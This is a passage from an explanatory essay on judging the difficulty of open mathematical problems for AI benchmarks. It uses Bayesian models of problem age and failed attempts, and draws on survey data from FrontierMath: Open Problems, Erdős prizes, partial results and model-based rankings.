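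Fame could also flatten the curve. Hisano and Sornette note that a conjecture is likely to reach a list like Wikipedia's only if it has resisted attempts to solve it or played a prominent part in mathematics. Many easy problems are solved before anyone lists them, so the listed ones resemble the hard group in the example above, where we learn little from further waiting. A broader list, such as Bloom's collection of Erdős problems, may mix easy and hard problems, and age might separate them better there. Age might also separate popular problems from neglected ones, because a problem that nobody works on is unlikely to be solved in any given year, however easy it is.

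The honeycomb conjecture shows that a problem's age can be a poor measure of how much work has gone into it. It states that a grid of regular hexagons divides the plane into equal areas with the least total boundary. Lipton dates it to 36 BCE or earlier, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If problems were solved at a rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of one lasting that long would be less than one in 100 million. This doesn't show that the conjecture was extraordinarily hard, because for most of those two thousand years hardly anyone was in a position to attempt it.

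Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, looked for a change in pace more directly. They took 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and averaged the time-to-proof for each year in which a proof appeared. They found no significant trend in the 32 averages and concluded that the pace at which people acquire knowledge had stayed about the same.

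The averages are too erratic to support much confidence in that conclusion, and a real change in pace could easily go unnoticed. The only conjecture listed for 1990 is the epsilon conjecture, which took three years. The three for 1994 took an average of 136 years: 15, 37 and, for Fermat's Last Theorem, 357. Kang and colleagues also left out every conjecture that was still open, because its time-to-proof was unknown, and every conjecture that turned out to be false, so their sample has the same gap as the 18 problems in New Scientist.

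### The rate changed in 2026

Every forecast above assumes that solutions will keep arriving at roughly the past pace. The AI results of 2026 broke that assumption. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. At a rate of 0.01 a year, mathematicians would solve about 40 of 4,000 problems in a year, so the release contained nearly six years' worth of full solutions. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from famous conjectures and OpenAI chose its own problems, but no plausible correction would reduce the release to a normal year's total.

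Very old problems were solved too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had stated in 1859. A year before the proof, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of one within the next 12 months at about 0.6%.

The chance that a problem is solved in a given year depends on the people and tools at work on it as well as on the problem itself. When the tools change, that chance can jump for thousands of problems at once, and past waiting times can't predict the jump. This makes forecasts in years unreliable, but age may still help to rank problems by difficulty. Suppose AI makes both groups in the earlier example ten times as likely to be solved each year, so that easy problems have a 50% chance and hard ones 5%. The average chance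 rises from 0.9% to 9% for 50-year-old problems and from 0.5% to 5% for 100-year-old problems. The older problems are still the better choice for a hard test. Even that ranking can fail if AI speeds up work on some kinds of problem much more than others.

Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort when machines can make many attempts quickly. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so thousands of attempts can fit into a week. That week barely adds to a problem's age, but a model that counts attempts would include them all.

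## Failed attempts: how much each one shows

Two problems of the same age can have very different histories of work, so the number of failed attempts tests the third premise more directly than age does. How much a failure shows depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed and how much it differed from earlier ones. A few simple models make both points precise, and any probability in them without a named source is illustrative.

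### Counting attempts

Laplace's rule, which Sempere applied to years, also works for attempts if every serious attempt on a problem has the same unknown chance p of success, independently of the others. For a given p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Averaging this over the rule's uniform prior, which makes all values of p equally likely, gives 1/(n + 1). The chance that n + 1 attempts all fail is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next attempt fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

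After 3 failures the next attempt has a 20% chance of success, and after 75 it has about 1.3%. Both counts are realistic. Contributors to the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, and Epoch AI reports estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Early failures lower the chance much more than late ones. The first three lower it from 50% to 20%, while the 73rd to 75th lower it only from 1.35% to 1.30%.

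As with years, the rule starts out too optimistic, since it gives the first attempt a 50% chance. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, met the same problem in forecasting when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. He replaced the uniform prior with a beta distribution, which works as if the forecaster had already seen α successes and β failures before the real trials began. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is α/(α + β + n). The uniform prior is the case α = β = 1.

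If the starting estimate counts as one imaginary success in N attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/N at first and 1/(N + n) after n failures. Seventy-five failures then cut a starting chance of 1/2 to 1/77, about 38 times lower, but cut 1/200 only to 1/275. Someone who thought the problem was very hard learns little from the failures because they already expected them. So when a tester gives a much-attempted problem a tiny chance of being solved, that estimate may come more from the tester's initial opinion than from the record of failures.

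The number of imaginary successes matters too, because it represents confidence in the starting estimate. In Davidson's example, the starting chance is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. The chance then falls to 1/600 with a tenth of an imaginary success, 1/150 with one and 1/105 with ten. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, mainly because the resulting changes look reasonable to him. The choice has to come from experience with similar problems, because the failures can't determine it.

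### Years and researcher-years

An attempt may last a week or ten years, so we measure effort in researcher-years and assume that solutions arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per researcher-year. The chance that an effort E produces no solution is then e<sup>−λE</sup>. A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ<sup>a−1</sup>e<sup>−bλ</sup> and whose mean is a/b. Multiplying that density by e<sup>−λE</sup> gives a density proportional to λ<sup>a−1</sup>e<sup>−(b+E)λ</sup>, so the updated distribution is Gamma(a, b + E). Effort without success therefore lowers the expected rate from a/b to a/(b + E).

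If a = 1 and b = 5, the expected rate before any work is 0.2 per researcher-year. A problem open for 80 years with only 2 researcher-years of effort has an expected rate of 1/7, or 0.143. A problem open for 10 years with 200 researcher-years of effort has an expected rate of 1/205, or 0.0049, about 29 times lower. Calendar years are not in the formula and matter only through the work done in them, so sorting these two problems by age would wrongly rank the first as harder.

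The same model gives a number for the budget reading of "beyond human reach". When a = 1, the chance of a solution within t more researcher-years is t/(b + E + t). With a budget of ten researcher-years, this chance is 10/17 (59%) for the old problem and 10/215 (4.7%) for the young one.

Davidson had to distinguish years from effort when he considered an extreme objection to his forecast, which was that people have wanted to automate their work since at least 5000 BC, so every year since then might count as a failed trial. Counting the years equally would give nearly 7,000 trials before 1956. He instead weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, so that an average year after 1956 counted as one trial. This reduced the total before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. The two thousand years during which the honeycomb conjecture stood open would likewise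 count as far fewer trials.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt derives nearly the same formula in a different way. The essay defines a problem's difficulty, D, as the amount of resources at which somebody solves it. A person with no idea of the scale of D should use a prior that is the same whatever units D is measured in. After E units of effort without success, D has a Pareto distribution, and the chance that the problem needs more than t further units is (E/(E + t))<sup>a</sup>. This is the gamma model with b = 0. If a = 1, there is an even chance that the problem needs at least as much work again as it has already received.

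For the problem with 200 researcher-years of work, the halfway point is 200 more in this version and 205 in the version with b = 5. For the problem with only 2, the halfway points are 2 and 7. The prior hardly matters once a problem has had a lot of work, but it dominates the estimate for an obscure one. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the exponent a from a broad class of solved problems. That would make problems look easier than they are unless the sample also included unsolved ones.

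A constant rate per researcher-year is also questionable, since the two-hundredth researcher-year on a problem probably adds less than the second. For AI research, Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 2 researcher-years to 20 then counts as about 231 trials, the same as going from 20 to 200. Under this definition, the problem with more work behind it is still judged harder, but each later researcher-year adds much less evidence of difficulty.

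### When attempts share a toolkit

Both models treat attempts as independent once the success rate is fixed. Yet people who work on a problem usually read the same papers and learn the same methods, so their failures may have a single cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared toolkit cannot solve the problem at all, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the toolkit is inadequate, n failures are certain. If it is adequate, their chance is 0.9<sup>n</sup>. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the toolkit is inadequate after n failures is

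0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9<sup>n</sup>).

This is about 26% after 3 failures, 67% after 20 and 99.9% after 75.

To see what this implies for a solver with other methods, suppose that in half of the initial 20% a second toolkit would solve the problem, and in the other half no method would.

| Failures | Shared toolkit is inadequate | Next attempt with it succeeds | Problem is solvable with one toolkit or the other |
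|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 90% |
| 3 | 26% | 7.4% | 87% |
| 20 | 67% | 3.3% | 66% |
| 75 | 99.9% | 0.015% | 50% |

*An illustrative model of failures that share a toolkit.*

The last column falls at first because each failure makes it less likely that the problem is one of the easier ones the shared toolkit can handle. It levels off at 50% once almost all the probability lies on the two cases in which the toolkit is useless. Failure is certain in both cases, so further failures cannot change their relative probabilities. A thousand more attempts with the same methods would move the figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

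Repeated failure shows fairly soon that the methods tried do not work, but further failures with them are almost no evidence about whether someone with different methods would succeed. Failed attempts also can't show whether a problem needs a new idea or has no solution in the form requested. The latter may be true of some problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

The 99.9% depends heavily on the assumption that an adequate toolkit succeeds exactly 10% of the time. Davidson made a similar calculation without that assumption. He started with a 20% probability that his goal was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1/10 chance of success on the first trial, but he treated the true success rate as unknown. After 64 failures, the probability of impossibility was 67%, whereas a fixed rate of 10% would give 99.5%. Continuing his calculation to 75 failures gives 70%. These probabilities are lower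 because a toolkit that solves the problem only once in a thousand tries explains the failures almost as well as one that can't solve it.

Davidson thought even 67% was an implausibly large change, and took it as a reason to start with a first-trial chance below 1/20. With a starting chance of 1/100, the probability of impossibility rose only to 29%. After 75 failures, the next attempt has well under a 1% chance of success whether the rate is treated as fixed or uncertain, so the difference matters little when deciding whether to try the same methods again, but it does matter when claiming that they cannot succeed.

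Long records of failure are also less surprising when the success rate is uncertain. If every problem had a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt, only about 0.04% of problems would remain unsolved after 75 attempts. If the rates vary between problems as in Davidson's calculation, with the same average of 10%, about 11% remain unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives this slow decline for language models that make many attempts at each question in a test. When success rates follow a beta distribution, the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as a power of k, much more slowly than the exponential decline that occurs when all questions have the same rate. A large collection of ordinary problems will therefore contain some with long records of failure.

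Many failures at a single problem also reveal only a limited amount about people's general ability. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares repeated attempts at one question to survey answers from several members of one household. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts, n attempts are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average success rate, and never to more than 1/ρ. The varying rates in the previous example imply ρ = 1/11, so 75 attempts at one problem are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A tester trying to find the limit of human ability would learn more from a few failures at each of many problems.

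In programming, one can sometimes tell the causes of failure apart. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) studies AI coding agents, which may fail because the task is hard, because the model is weak, or because one particular run went wrong. Only a bad run is worth repeating with the same model. The study could identify bad runs because the same model solved the same task in other runs. But the signals it tested for predicting failure during a run mostly reflected how hard the task was and which model was used. Failed attempts at an open problem can't even be compared with successful ones, because nobody has solved it.

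### Bad approach or hard problem

The two-toolkit example assumes that some problems can't be solved by any method, so failure with one toolkit permanently lowers the chance that the other will work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) analyzes a model in which failure need not have this lasting effect. A solver thinks of approaches, each either valid or flawed. A valid approach eventually works, quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard, but a flawed one never does. After a failure, the solver can't tell whether the approach was flawed or the problem is hard.

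In one of Wu's numerical examples, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an approach has a 75% chance of being valid. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort on an easy problem and 1 on a hard one. If the solver keeps working on a single approach without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to about 60% after one unit of effort, then falls to 53% after three units and 50.5% after five. By then the solver is nearly sure that the approach is flawed. Wu calls effort on a flawed approach "completely uninformative" about difficulty.

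In this model, persistent work on one idea is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is hard than moderate work on that idea. The result depends on Wu's assumption that the validity of one approach is independent of the validity of another. If two approaches rely on the same theorem, and that theorem is too weak, the failure of the first is also evidence that the second will fail.

Wu's model also gives a reason to return to abandoned ideas. When a second approach fails, the solver becomes more inclined to think the problem is hard. But even a valid approach takes a long time on a hard problem, so the first approach's failure now counts less against it. The best strategy therefore alternates between new approaches and old ones. Approaches that people have tried and dropped may still work.

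Failures have a different effect when each one rules out a possibility for good. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If it is there, every drawer is equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%.

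In the toolkit model, each failure always makes the next attempt less promising, because each person is in effect searching the same drawer. Mathematicians come closer to the desk search if they know what others tried and choose something else, though nobody can list all the approaches in advance. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) shows that failures can make a searcher more optimistic about the remaining research projects even if nobody can finish the search. In its model, projects differ so much that a rational searcher never examines them all, perhaps none can succeed, and the search may never end.

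### Attempts that end early

A problem's reputation can make people give up before they have really tested their methods. When Epoch AI gave its pilot problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models too sometimes recognized a problem as open and stopped trying. Such a failure reflects the problem's reputation and is little evidence that the problem is hard.

In the gamma model, attempts count in proportion to their length, so a hundred people who each spend a week on a problem contribute about two researcher-years. In the toolkit model, the tester has to leave out attempts that never gave the methods a fair trial. If this leaves only 20 of 75 recorded attempts, the probability that the toolkit is inadequate drops from 99.9% to 67%. A problem's reputation for difficulty may even sustain itself if it leads people to make only brief attempts, whose failure then adds to the reputation.

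Adding up short attempts can still overstate the evidence. Suppose a mathematician has a 10% chance each month of finding the right idea, and then needs three more months to turn it into a proof. Someone who works for twelve months in a row has a 61% chance of success, because an idea found in any of the first nine months leaves enough time. Four people who each stop after three months put in the same total time but have no chance of success, because even an idea found in the first month would need three more months of work.

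In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) measured these two stages separately for AI models on 57 olympiad problems. To test how well each model could carry out a proof once it had the idea, they gave it a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 runs with the sketch within the first of eight equal blocks of computing. Its main obstacle was finding the idea, so its success rate in short runs predicted its long runs well. Claude Opus 4.8 often needed more time even with the sketch. Forecasts of its long runs from short ones alone had a typical error of 7.2 solved runs out of 171, and including the time needed to carry out a proof reduced this to 2.9. An open problem may take months of work after someone finds the main idea, and many brief failures are then weak evidence of what one long attempt would achieve.

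### Failures that nobody published

Mathematicians usually publish a solution if they find one, but many failed attempts go unrecorded, so the recorded number is a minimum. If only one in five serious failed attempts is recorded, 3 recorded failures correspond to 15 actual ones. Under the toolkit model, the probability that the toolkit is inadequate is then 55% instead of 26%. Under the uniform prior, the next attempt's chance of success is 5.9% instead of 20%.

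The share of failed attempts that go unrecorded probably varies between problems, so recorded counts may rank problems in the wrong order. A problem that yields partial results can leave many papers, while one that defeats everyone completely may leave none and look untried. Researchers also repeat one another's unpublished attempts, because they can't avoid a dead end that no one has described. Hidden failures should raise the estimate of past effort, but each may add less than a published failure that sent later researchers in another direction.

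### Partial results

All the models so far record only whether an attempt solved the problem, but a failed attempt can still make the next one easier. Davidson allows for this with models in which success requires several steps in sequence. The chance of success in the next trial starts very low, rises as steps are completed, and then declines as continued failure suggests that some step is very hard. Early failures carry almost no information, because nobody could have finished the whole sequence so soon.

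A problem might need three steps, with a 10% chance of completing the next step in each researcher-year. If twenty researcher-years have produced no steps, the chance of a full solution within ten more is 7%. If they have produced two, it is 65%. The record of failure to solve the problem is the same in both cases. Davidson found that his simpler model and the sequential one gave forecasts within a factor of about two of each other after a few decades, but this was for a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain, and partial results can provide some of that knowledge.

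Partial results are evidence that the toolkit is adequate only if they are steps toward the solution. Mathematicians may prove many special cases with a method that can never reach the general one, and they seldom know how many steps a proof will need. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the partial result would be with an adequate toolkit than with an inadequate one. After 20 failures, the toolkit model gives a 67% probability that the toolkit is inadequate. A partial result that is four times as likely with an adequate toolkit lowers this to 34%. A special case that people could have proved just as easily with either toolkit leaves it at 67%, regardless of the number of papers about it.

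## Estimating past effort: surveys, prizes and tiers

To apply these models to a real problem, a tester must estimate how much work people have already put into it. Mathematicians rarely log the hours they spend on problems they fail to solve, so the estimate has to come from specialists' memories or from indirect signs such as prizes and papers.

The timing of an estimate also matters. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who sits on the editorial board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, said that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the proof afterwards. But he called this a little dangerous when testing AI, because people can dismiss a problem as easy once a model has solved it. An estimate recorded before the solution makes that harder to do.

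### The survey behind FrontierMath: Open Problems

For the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, released in January 2026, Epoch AI asked the contributor of each of the 14 problems to fill out a short survey. Two of the questions concerned effort: how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at the problem (answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100), and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it (from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years).

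The number of attempts is a claim about the past, which other specialists could in principle correct. But it counts people, while the models of effort need researcher-years. Greg Burnham, who leads the project, told Litt in the interview that his team had considered measuring difficulty by how many mathematicians had tried, for how long, and perhaps how senior they were. Of these, the survey asked only how many had tried.

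Contributors may also disagree about what counts as a serious attempt. Litt thinks that almost everyone gives some thought to famous problems, but that people often wish to solve one and then try nothing. Specialists know their own field well. Litt, who has worked for years on the p-curvature conjecture, a question about differential equations, guesses that fewer than 20 people are active on it and expects that he knows them all. He recalls that more people worked on it from the 1980s to the early 2000s, until they got stuck. A contributor would find it much harder to count that earlier group, especially those who published nothing.

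A count of mathematicians also leaves out computing. Epoch AI warns that nobody has applied industrial-scale resources to most of the problems. A company could therefore solve one by running a well-designed search on a supercomputer for a month, with less mathematical insight than the problem's history suggests it needs.

The time estimates are weaker still, and the contributors warned that they might be no better than noise. Epoch AI replies that such a large range must carry at least a bit of information, but random guesses can also be far apart. A better check would be to ask several specialists about the same problem and see whether their estimates agree.

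If the guesses are informative but rough, they can still distinguish problems at opposite ends of the range. The geometric mean of 1–4 weeks is 2 weeks, and that of 3–10 years is about 286 weeks. Even if the low guess were ten times too short and the high one ten times too long, the true times would be 20 and 29 weeks, still in the same order. Neighboring answers such as 1–3 months and 3–12 months have geometric means that differ by a factor of only 3.5, so errors much smaller than tenfold could reverse their order.

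Litt objects altogether to using solving time as a measure of difficulty. The best students have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet he thinks many of those problems would take a professional mathematician longer. Contestants can rely on a limited set of techniques, while a researcher has to consider everything. The time needed can also depend on what other people discover. Litt began thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024 using a result proved in 2023, which an estimate made in 2016 could not have accounted for.

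### Two survey entries compared

Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* and *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* each give a full set of survey answers. The first problem is to find a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M₂₃. This group is one of the 26 sporadic groups, collections of symmetries that belong to no infinite family, and was the last one without a known polynomial of this kind. The second problem is about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The goal is to find a general way to build hypergraphs that avoid a certain pattern and are larger than anyone had managed before.

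| Survey entry | M₂₃ polynomial | Hypergraph problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Benchmark staff | Will Brian, a mathematician |
| People highly familiar with it | About 100 | About 10 |
| People who made a serious attempt | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Guessed time for an expert | 3–12 months | 1–3 months |
| Notability | Major advance | Moderately interesting |
| Expected place of publication | Strong specialty journal | Standard specialty journal |
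| Chance that it is solvable as stated | 95–99% | 95–99% |

*Survey answers for two problems in the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems.*

The two problems have the same recorded number of attempts, so Laplace's rule gives the next attempt the same chance of success on each, between 8% and 14%. But at least half of the people who knew the hypergraph problem well had tried it seriously, compared with only 5% to 10% of those who knew the M₂₃ problem well. The rest may have thought the M₂₃ problem out of reach, which would be a sign of difficulty, or they may have preferred to work on something else, which would not. The survey data don't show which explanation is right.

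The survey answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose five people each worked on the hypergraph problem for as long as the best-placed person would need for an even chance of solving it, and each had that same chance, independently of the others. All five would fail 1 time in 32, and ten such people would all fail about 1 time in 1,000. If the typical attempt was a tenth as long (three to nine days), five failures would be about 71% likely and ten would be 50% likely. The answers are therefore consistent if most attempts were short. If the attempts were long, the people who made them may have been less well placed, they may have all met the same obstacle, or the guess about the time needed may have been too optimistic.

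The survey's guess that M₂₃ would take one expert 3 to 12 months is hard to reconcile with Litt's view. He called the problem probably hard and said a bunch of people had thought about it. He was confident that it would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its mathematics budget on it, which would be a much larger effort. He put that budget at $200 million a year. Both estimates date from before August 2026, when Epoch AI recorded a solution by people working with AI. The length of that project would not show which estimate was right, because the AI did part of the work.

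### Notability is not difficulty

Contributors to the pilot also rated how notable a solution would be. In the expanded version of July 2026, the editorial board reviewed the problems for notability. Epoch AI defines four tiers.

- **Moderately interesting:** besides meeting the age and attempt requirements described earlier, the problem is linked to wider questions, though no major research program treats it as a priority.
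- **Solid result:** good specialists would be pleased to solve problems like this one in their typical work, but few people outside the subfield would pay much attention.
- **Major advance:** a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, which would be a candidate for one of the best of the year.

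Age and attempts appear only in the definition of the lowest tier. The other three tiers are defined by how many people would care about a solution and how much, so a problem in any of them could still turn out to be easy.

For example, Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* describes a problem in the breakthrough tier, the highest rating. A knot has unknotting number one if passing one strand through another a single time is enough to untie it. The task is to find a procedure that recognizes such knots. The contributor was optimistic that one exists and that computers could run it on knot diagrams of moderate size. The problem can still belong in the top tier because an answer would matter to many mathematicians however long it took to find.

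Litt agrees that interest and difficulty are different, but says they correlate because people try to solve interesting problems, and the ones that remain unsolved are hard. The correlation therefore depends on people having tried. An important question that appeared last month has had little time to attract attempts, so its importance is hardly any evidence that it is difficult.

Notability ratings can also change after a solution. The hypergraph problem was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Brian and Paul Larson, who failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* compares Brian's earlier ratings with his reaction after GPT-5.4 Pro helped to solve it. He had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialty journal, and he still planned to publish it. But in July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because,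 in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum standard for notability. It was also only seven years old by then, and the lowest tier now requires ten.

The removal may have been justified, but it biases the remaining list. If solved problems are more likely than unsolved ones to look unworthy in hindsight, removing them will make success on the list seem rarer than it was. Epoch AI was aware of the risk of downgrading a solved problem, and had chosen the lower tier where more than one seemed plausible. A tester who wants to compare the ratings with later results should keep the original list, including the problems since removed.

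### The other FrontierMath tiers

Epoch AI also uses the word "tier" for a different collection, FrontierMath: Tiers 1–4, which has several hundred unpublished problems. Mathematicians wrote them to test AI and already knew the answers. According to Epoch AI, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that a revised version, released on 12 June 2026, has 338 problems.

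These tiers are meant to measure difficulty, and none of the problems is beyond human ability, since at least one person could solve each of them. Litt points out that someone trying to write a hard problem, especially outside their own specialty, may write one that is hard for them but easy for an expert in that field. Writers are also busy, so they tend to choose questions they already know how to answer with existing techniques.

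Models have not always scored lower on problems graded as harder. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems in OpenAI's tests, barely below its average across the set. The benchmark also rates each problem for background (the knowledge it requires), execution (the work needed to carry out a solution) and creativity. Burnham told Litt that scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think fell as the background and execution ratings rose, but did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

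Litt's explanation is that a question can test different abilities in people and in models. A person who doesn't know an intermediate result must realize that it might be true, then prove it or look for it. A model trained on most of the literature may be able to reproduce the result, so it needs much less reasoning. This could distort estimates for open problems too. If people have failed at a problem because no one knew both of two distant results, a contributor may rate it as needing a great deal of creativity when a model needs only to combine them.

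### Erdős's cash prizes

Erdős set prizes for some of his problems before anyone had solved them, so hindsight could not affect the amounts. He generally offered more for problems he thought were harder. The size of a prize therefore indicates how hard one very experienced mathematician expected the problem to be, even if nobody recorded the failed attempts to solve it.

Prize amounts are less informative when they depend on the answer. Erdős offered $100 for a proof that the gap between consecutive primes grows twice in a row infinitely often, but $25,000 for a disproof. He was certain the statement was true, so the larger prize reflects his confidence rather than the problem's difficulty. William Banks, Tristan Freiberg and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh later proved it. A tester who recorded only the larger amount would have ranked the problem above almost every other problem Erdős posed.

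Inflation is another difficulty, since $100 in 1950 was worth about as much as $650 in 1996, the year Erdős died. He also changed some offers. For example, he raised the prize from $3,000 to $5,000 for the conjecture that a set of whole numbers must contain arithmetic progressions of every length if the sum of its members' reciprocals is infinite. An increase like this may reflect further failures, or it may only keep up with prices. A tester would need the date and exact terms of each offer to use prizes at all.

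Most of his problems never had a prize, but that doesn't mean he thought they were easy. He may not have considered their difficulty at all when he posed a question in the middle of a paper. Prizes also attract attention, so a problem with a prize may have a longer record of failure than an equally hard problem without one. The prize and the number of attempts are therefore not independent evidence of difficulty.

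### Partial results and citations

Papers with partial results show that somebody worked on a problem and made progress. They are also dated, so a tester can reconstruct what had been published before the problem was solved. But they leave out effort that produced nothing publishable, and they increasingly record work by machines.

Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* gives an example. A triangular book is a graph made of triangles, called pages, that all share one edge. The problem is to find how many points a fully connected network needs so that, however its links are colored in two colors, it contains a book with n − 1 pages in the first color or a book with n pages in the second. Mathematicians proved in 1978 that 4n − 1 points are always enough. They later showed that this is the smallest number that works for every n up to 21 and for infinitely many other n, but whether it is the smallest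 for all n is still an open question.

By May 2026, David Turturean had used AI models to extend the result to every n up to 56 and to two more infinite families. Other researchers used AI to add further cases over the summer. In September, someone judging only by the length of this record might infer a large, sustained human effort, although much of the progress had come from a few months of computing. A measure of past human effort should therefore count only results from before these models became useful, or record how each result came about.

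Citations are an even less direct measure of effort. When asked whether one could tell how much effort a problem had received, Litt suggested counting citations of the paper that posed it. His example was a 1996 paper that contained the harder version of Erdős problem #124 and had 14 citations. That is not many for its age, and most of them probably concern other problems, since the paper contains many. Citation counts can also mislead for famous problems, as many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making meaningful progress toward proving it. Litt concluded that it was very hard to evaluate difficulty this way.

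### One expert's selection

Epoch AI relied on one person's judgment to select the problems for FrontierMath Erdős. It asked Bloom for his favorite unsolved Erdős problems, ones he believed were both mathematically significant and difficult (Epoch AI, 2026). He chose 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026. Bloom had spent years assembling the list of Erdős problems and its references, so he could draw on knowledge that a count of papers would miss, such as which problems his colleagues had discussed and given up on.

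Epoch AI calls this approach highly subjective. Bloom's choices also combine difficulty with significance, so a very hard problem that he considered unimportant would be missing. He either included a problem or left it out, so the selection doesn't rank the 68 problems against one another. But he made the choices on a clear date, before any of the problems had a known solution.

In the first tests, Epoch AI gave models a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3% of the set. This low score is consistent with Bloom's judgment, but it doesn't show that the problems he picked are harder than a random selection. To show that, a tester would have to give the same model the same budget per problem on a random sample of the 584 problems he left out.

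### Rankings by language models

A language model can compare far more problems than a mathematician has time to study. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses several models to compare problems in pairs, combines their judgments into a ranking of 1,273 problems, and displays the top 500. Judgments by OpenAI's models and Claude have a weight of 1.00, those by GLM 0.95 and those by DeepSeek 0.90. ProofAtlas refitted the ranking 1,000 times on resampled comparisons to see how much each position varied.

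The models rank problems by importance, including how central a problem is to its field, how famous it is, and whether its solution would have practical uses. ProofAtlas says the ranking is not a forecast of which problems will be solved next. Using it to estimate difficulty would again confuse notability with difficulty, and fame would add another bias, since the models were trained on more text about famous problems. The ranges around each rank show how stable the ranking is when the comparisons vary, so they don't correct for these errors, which all the models could share.

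One could instead ask the models which of two problems is harder. Their answers would probably draw on the same papers and reputations that people use, so agreement between a model and a specialist would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two specialists who had tried different approaches. If a model was trained after a solution appeared, its training data might also include the proof, and its answer would then reflect hindsight.

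ProofAtlas avoids part of that difficulty by fixing the ranks in each edition and keeping solved problems available with their original ranks. Someone could therefore use the edition of 6 October 2026 as a dated prediction to test whether importance is related to when problems are solved. However, only 148 of its 500 entries have separately dated status notes, so they would first have to check whether the other problems were still open on that date.

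## Old problems that few people tried

If a problem has no prize, no partial results and no specialist who remembers working on it, people have probably put very little effort into it. Many of the problems on Bloom's list are like this. In November 2025, in a discussion among Lean users (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*; Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom wrote that the site is meant to include all of Erdős's problems, that many will turn out to be easy or unimportant, and that some may be open only because nobody has read them for decades.

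Mathematicians have little reason to go back to such problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that the solution to an obscure Erdős problem often goes unnoticed, is rarely worth sending to a journal and rarely attracts citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the problems stand alone, so solving one doesn't necessarily lead to anything else.

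An easy problem that people neglect can be as likely to stay open for decades as a hard one that they work on. Suppose the easy problem has a solution rate of 0.5 per researcher-year but receives only 0.01 researcher-years of work each year, or about half a week. The hard problem has a rate of 0.005 and receives a full researcher-year each year. Both then have a yearly solution rate of 0.005 and a 74% chance of staying open for 60 years. But one more researcher-year of work has a 39% chance of solving the easy problem and a 0.5% chance of solving the hard one.

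A list of open problems makes it easy to mistake a neglected problem for a hard one, because problems that are both easy and popular are soon solved and removed. The old problems that remain are a mixture of hard ones and ones that hardly anyone tried.

### The hard core and the long tail

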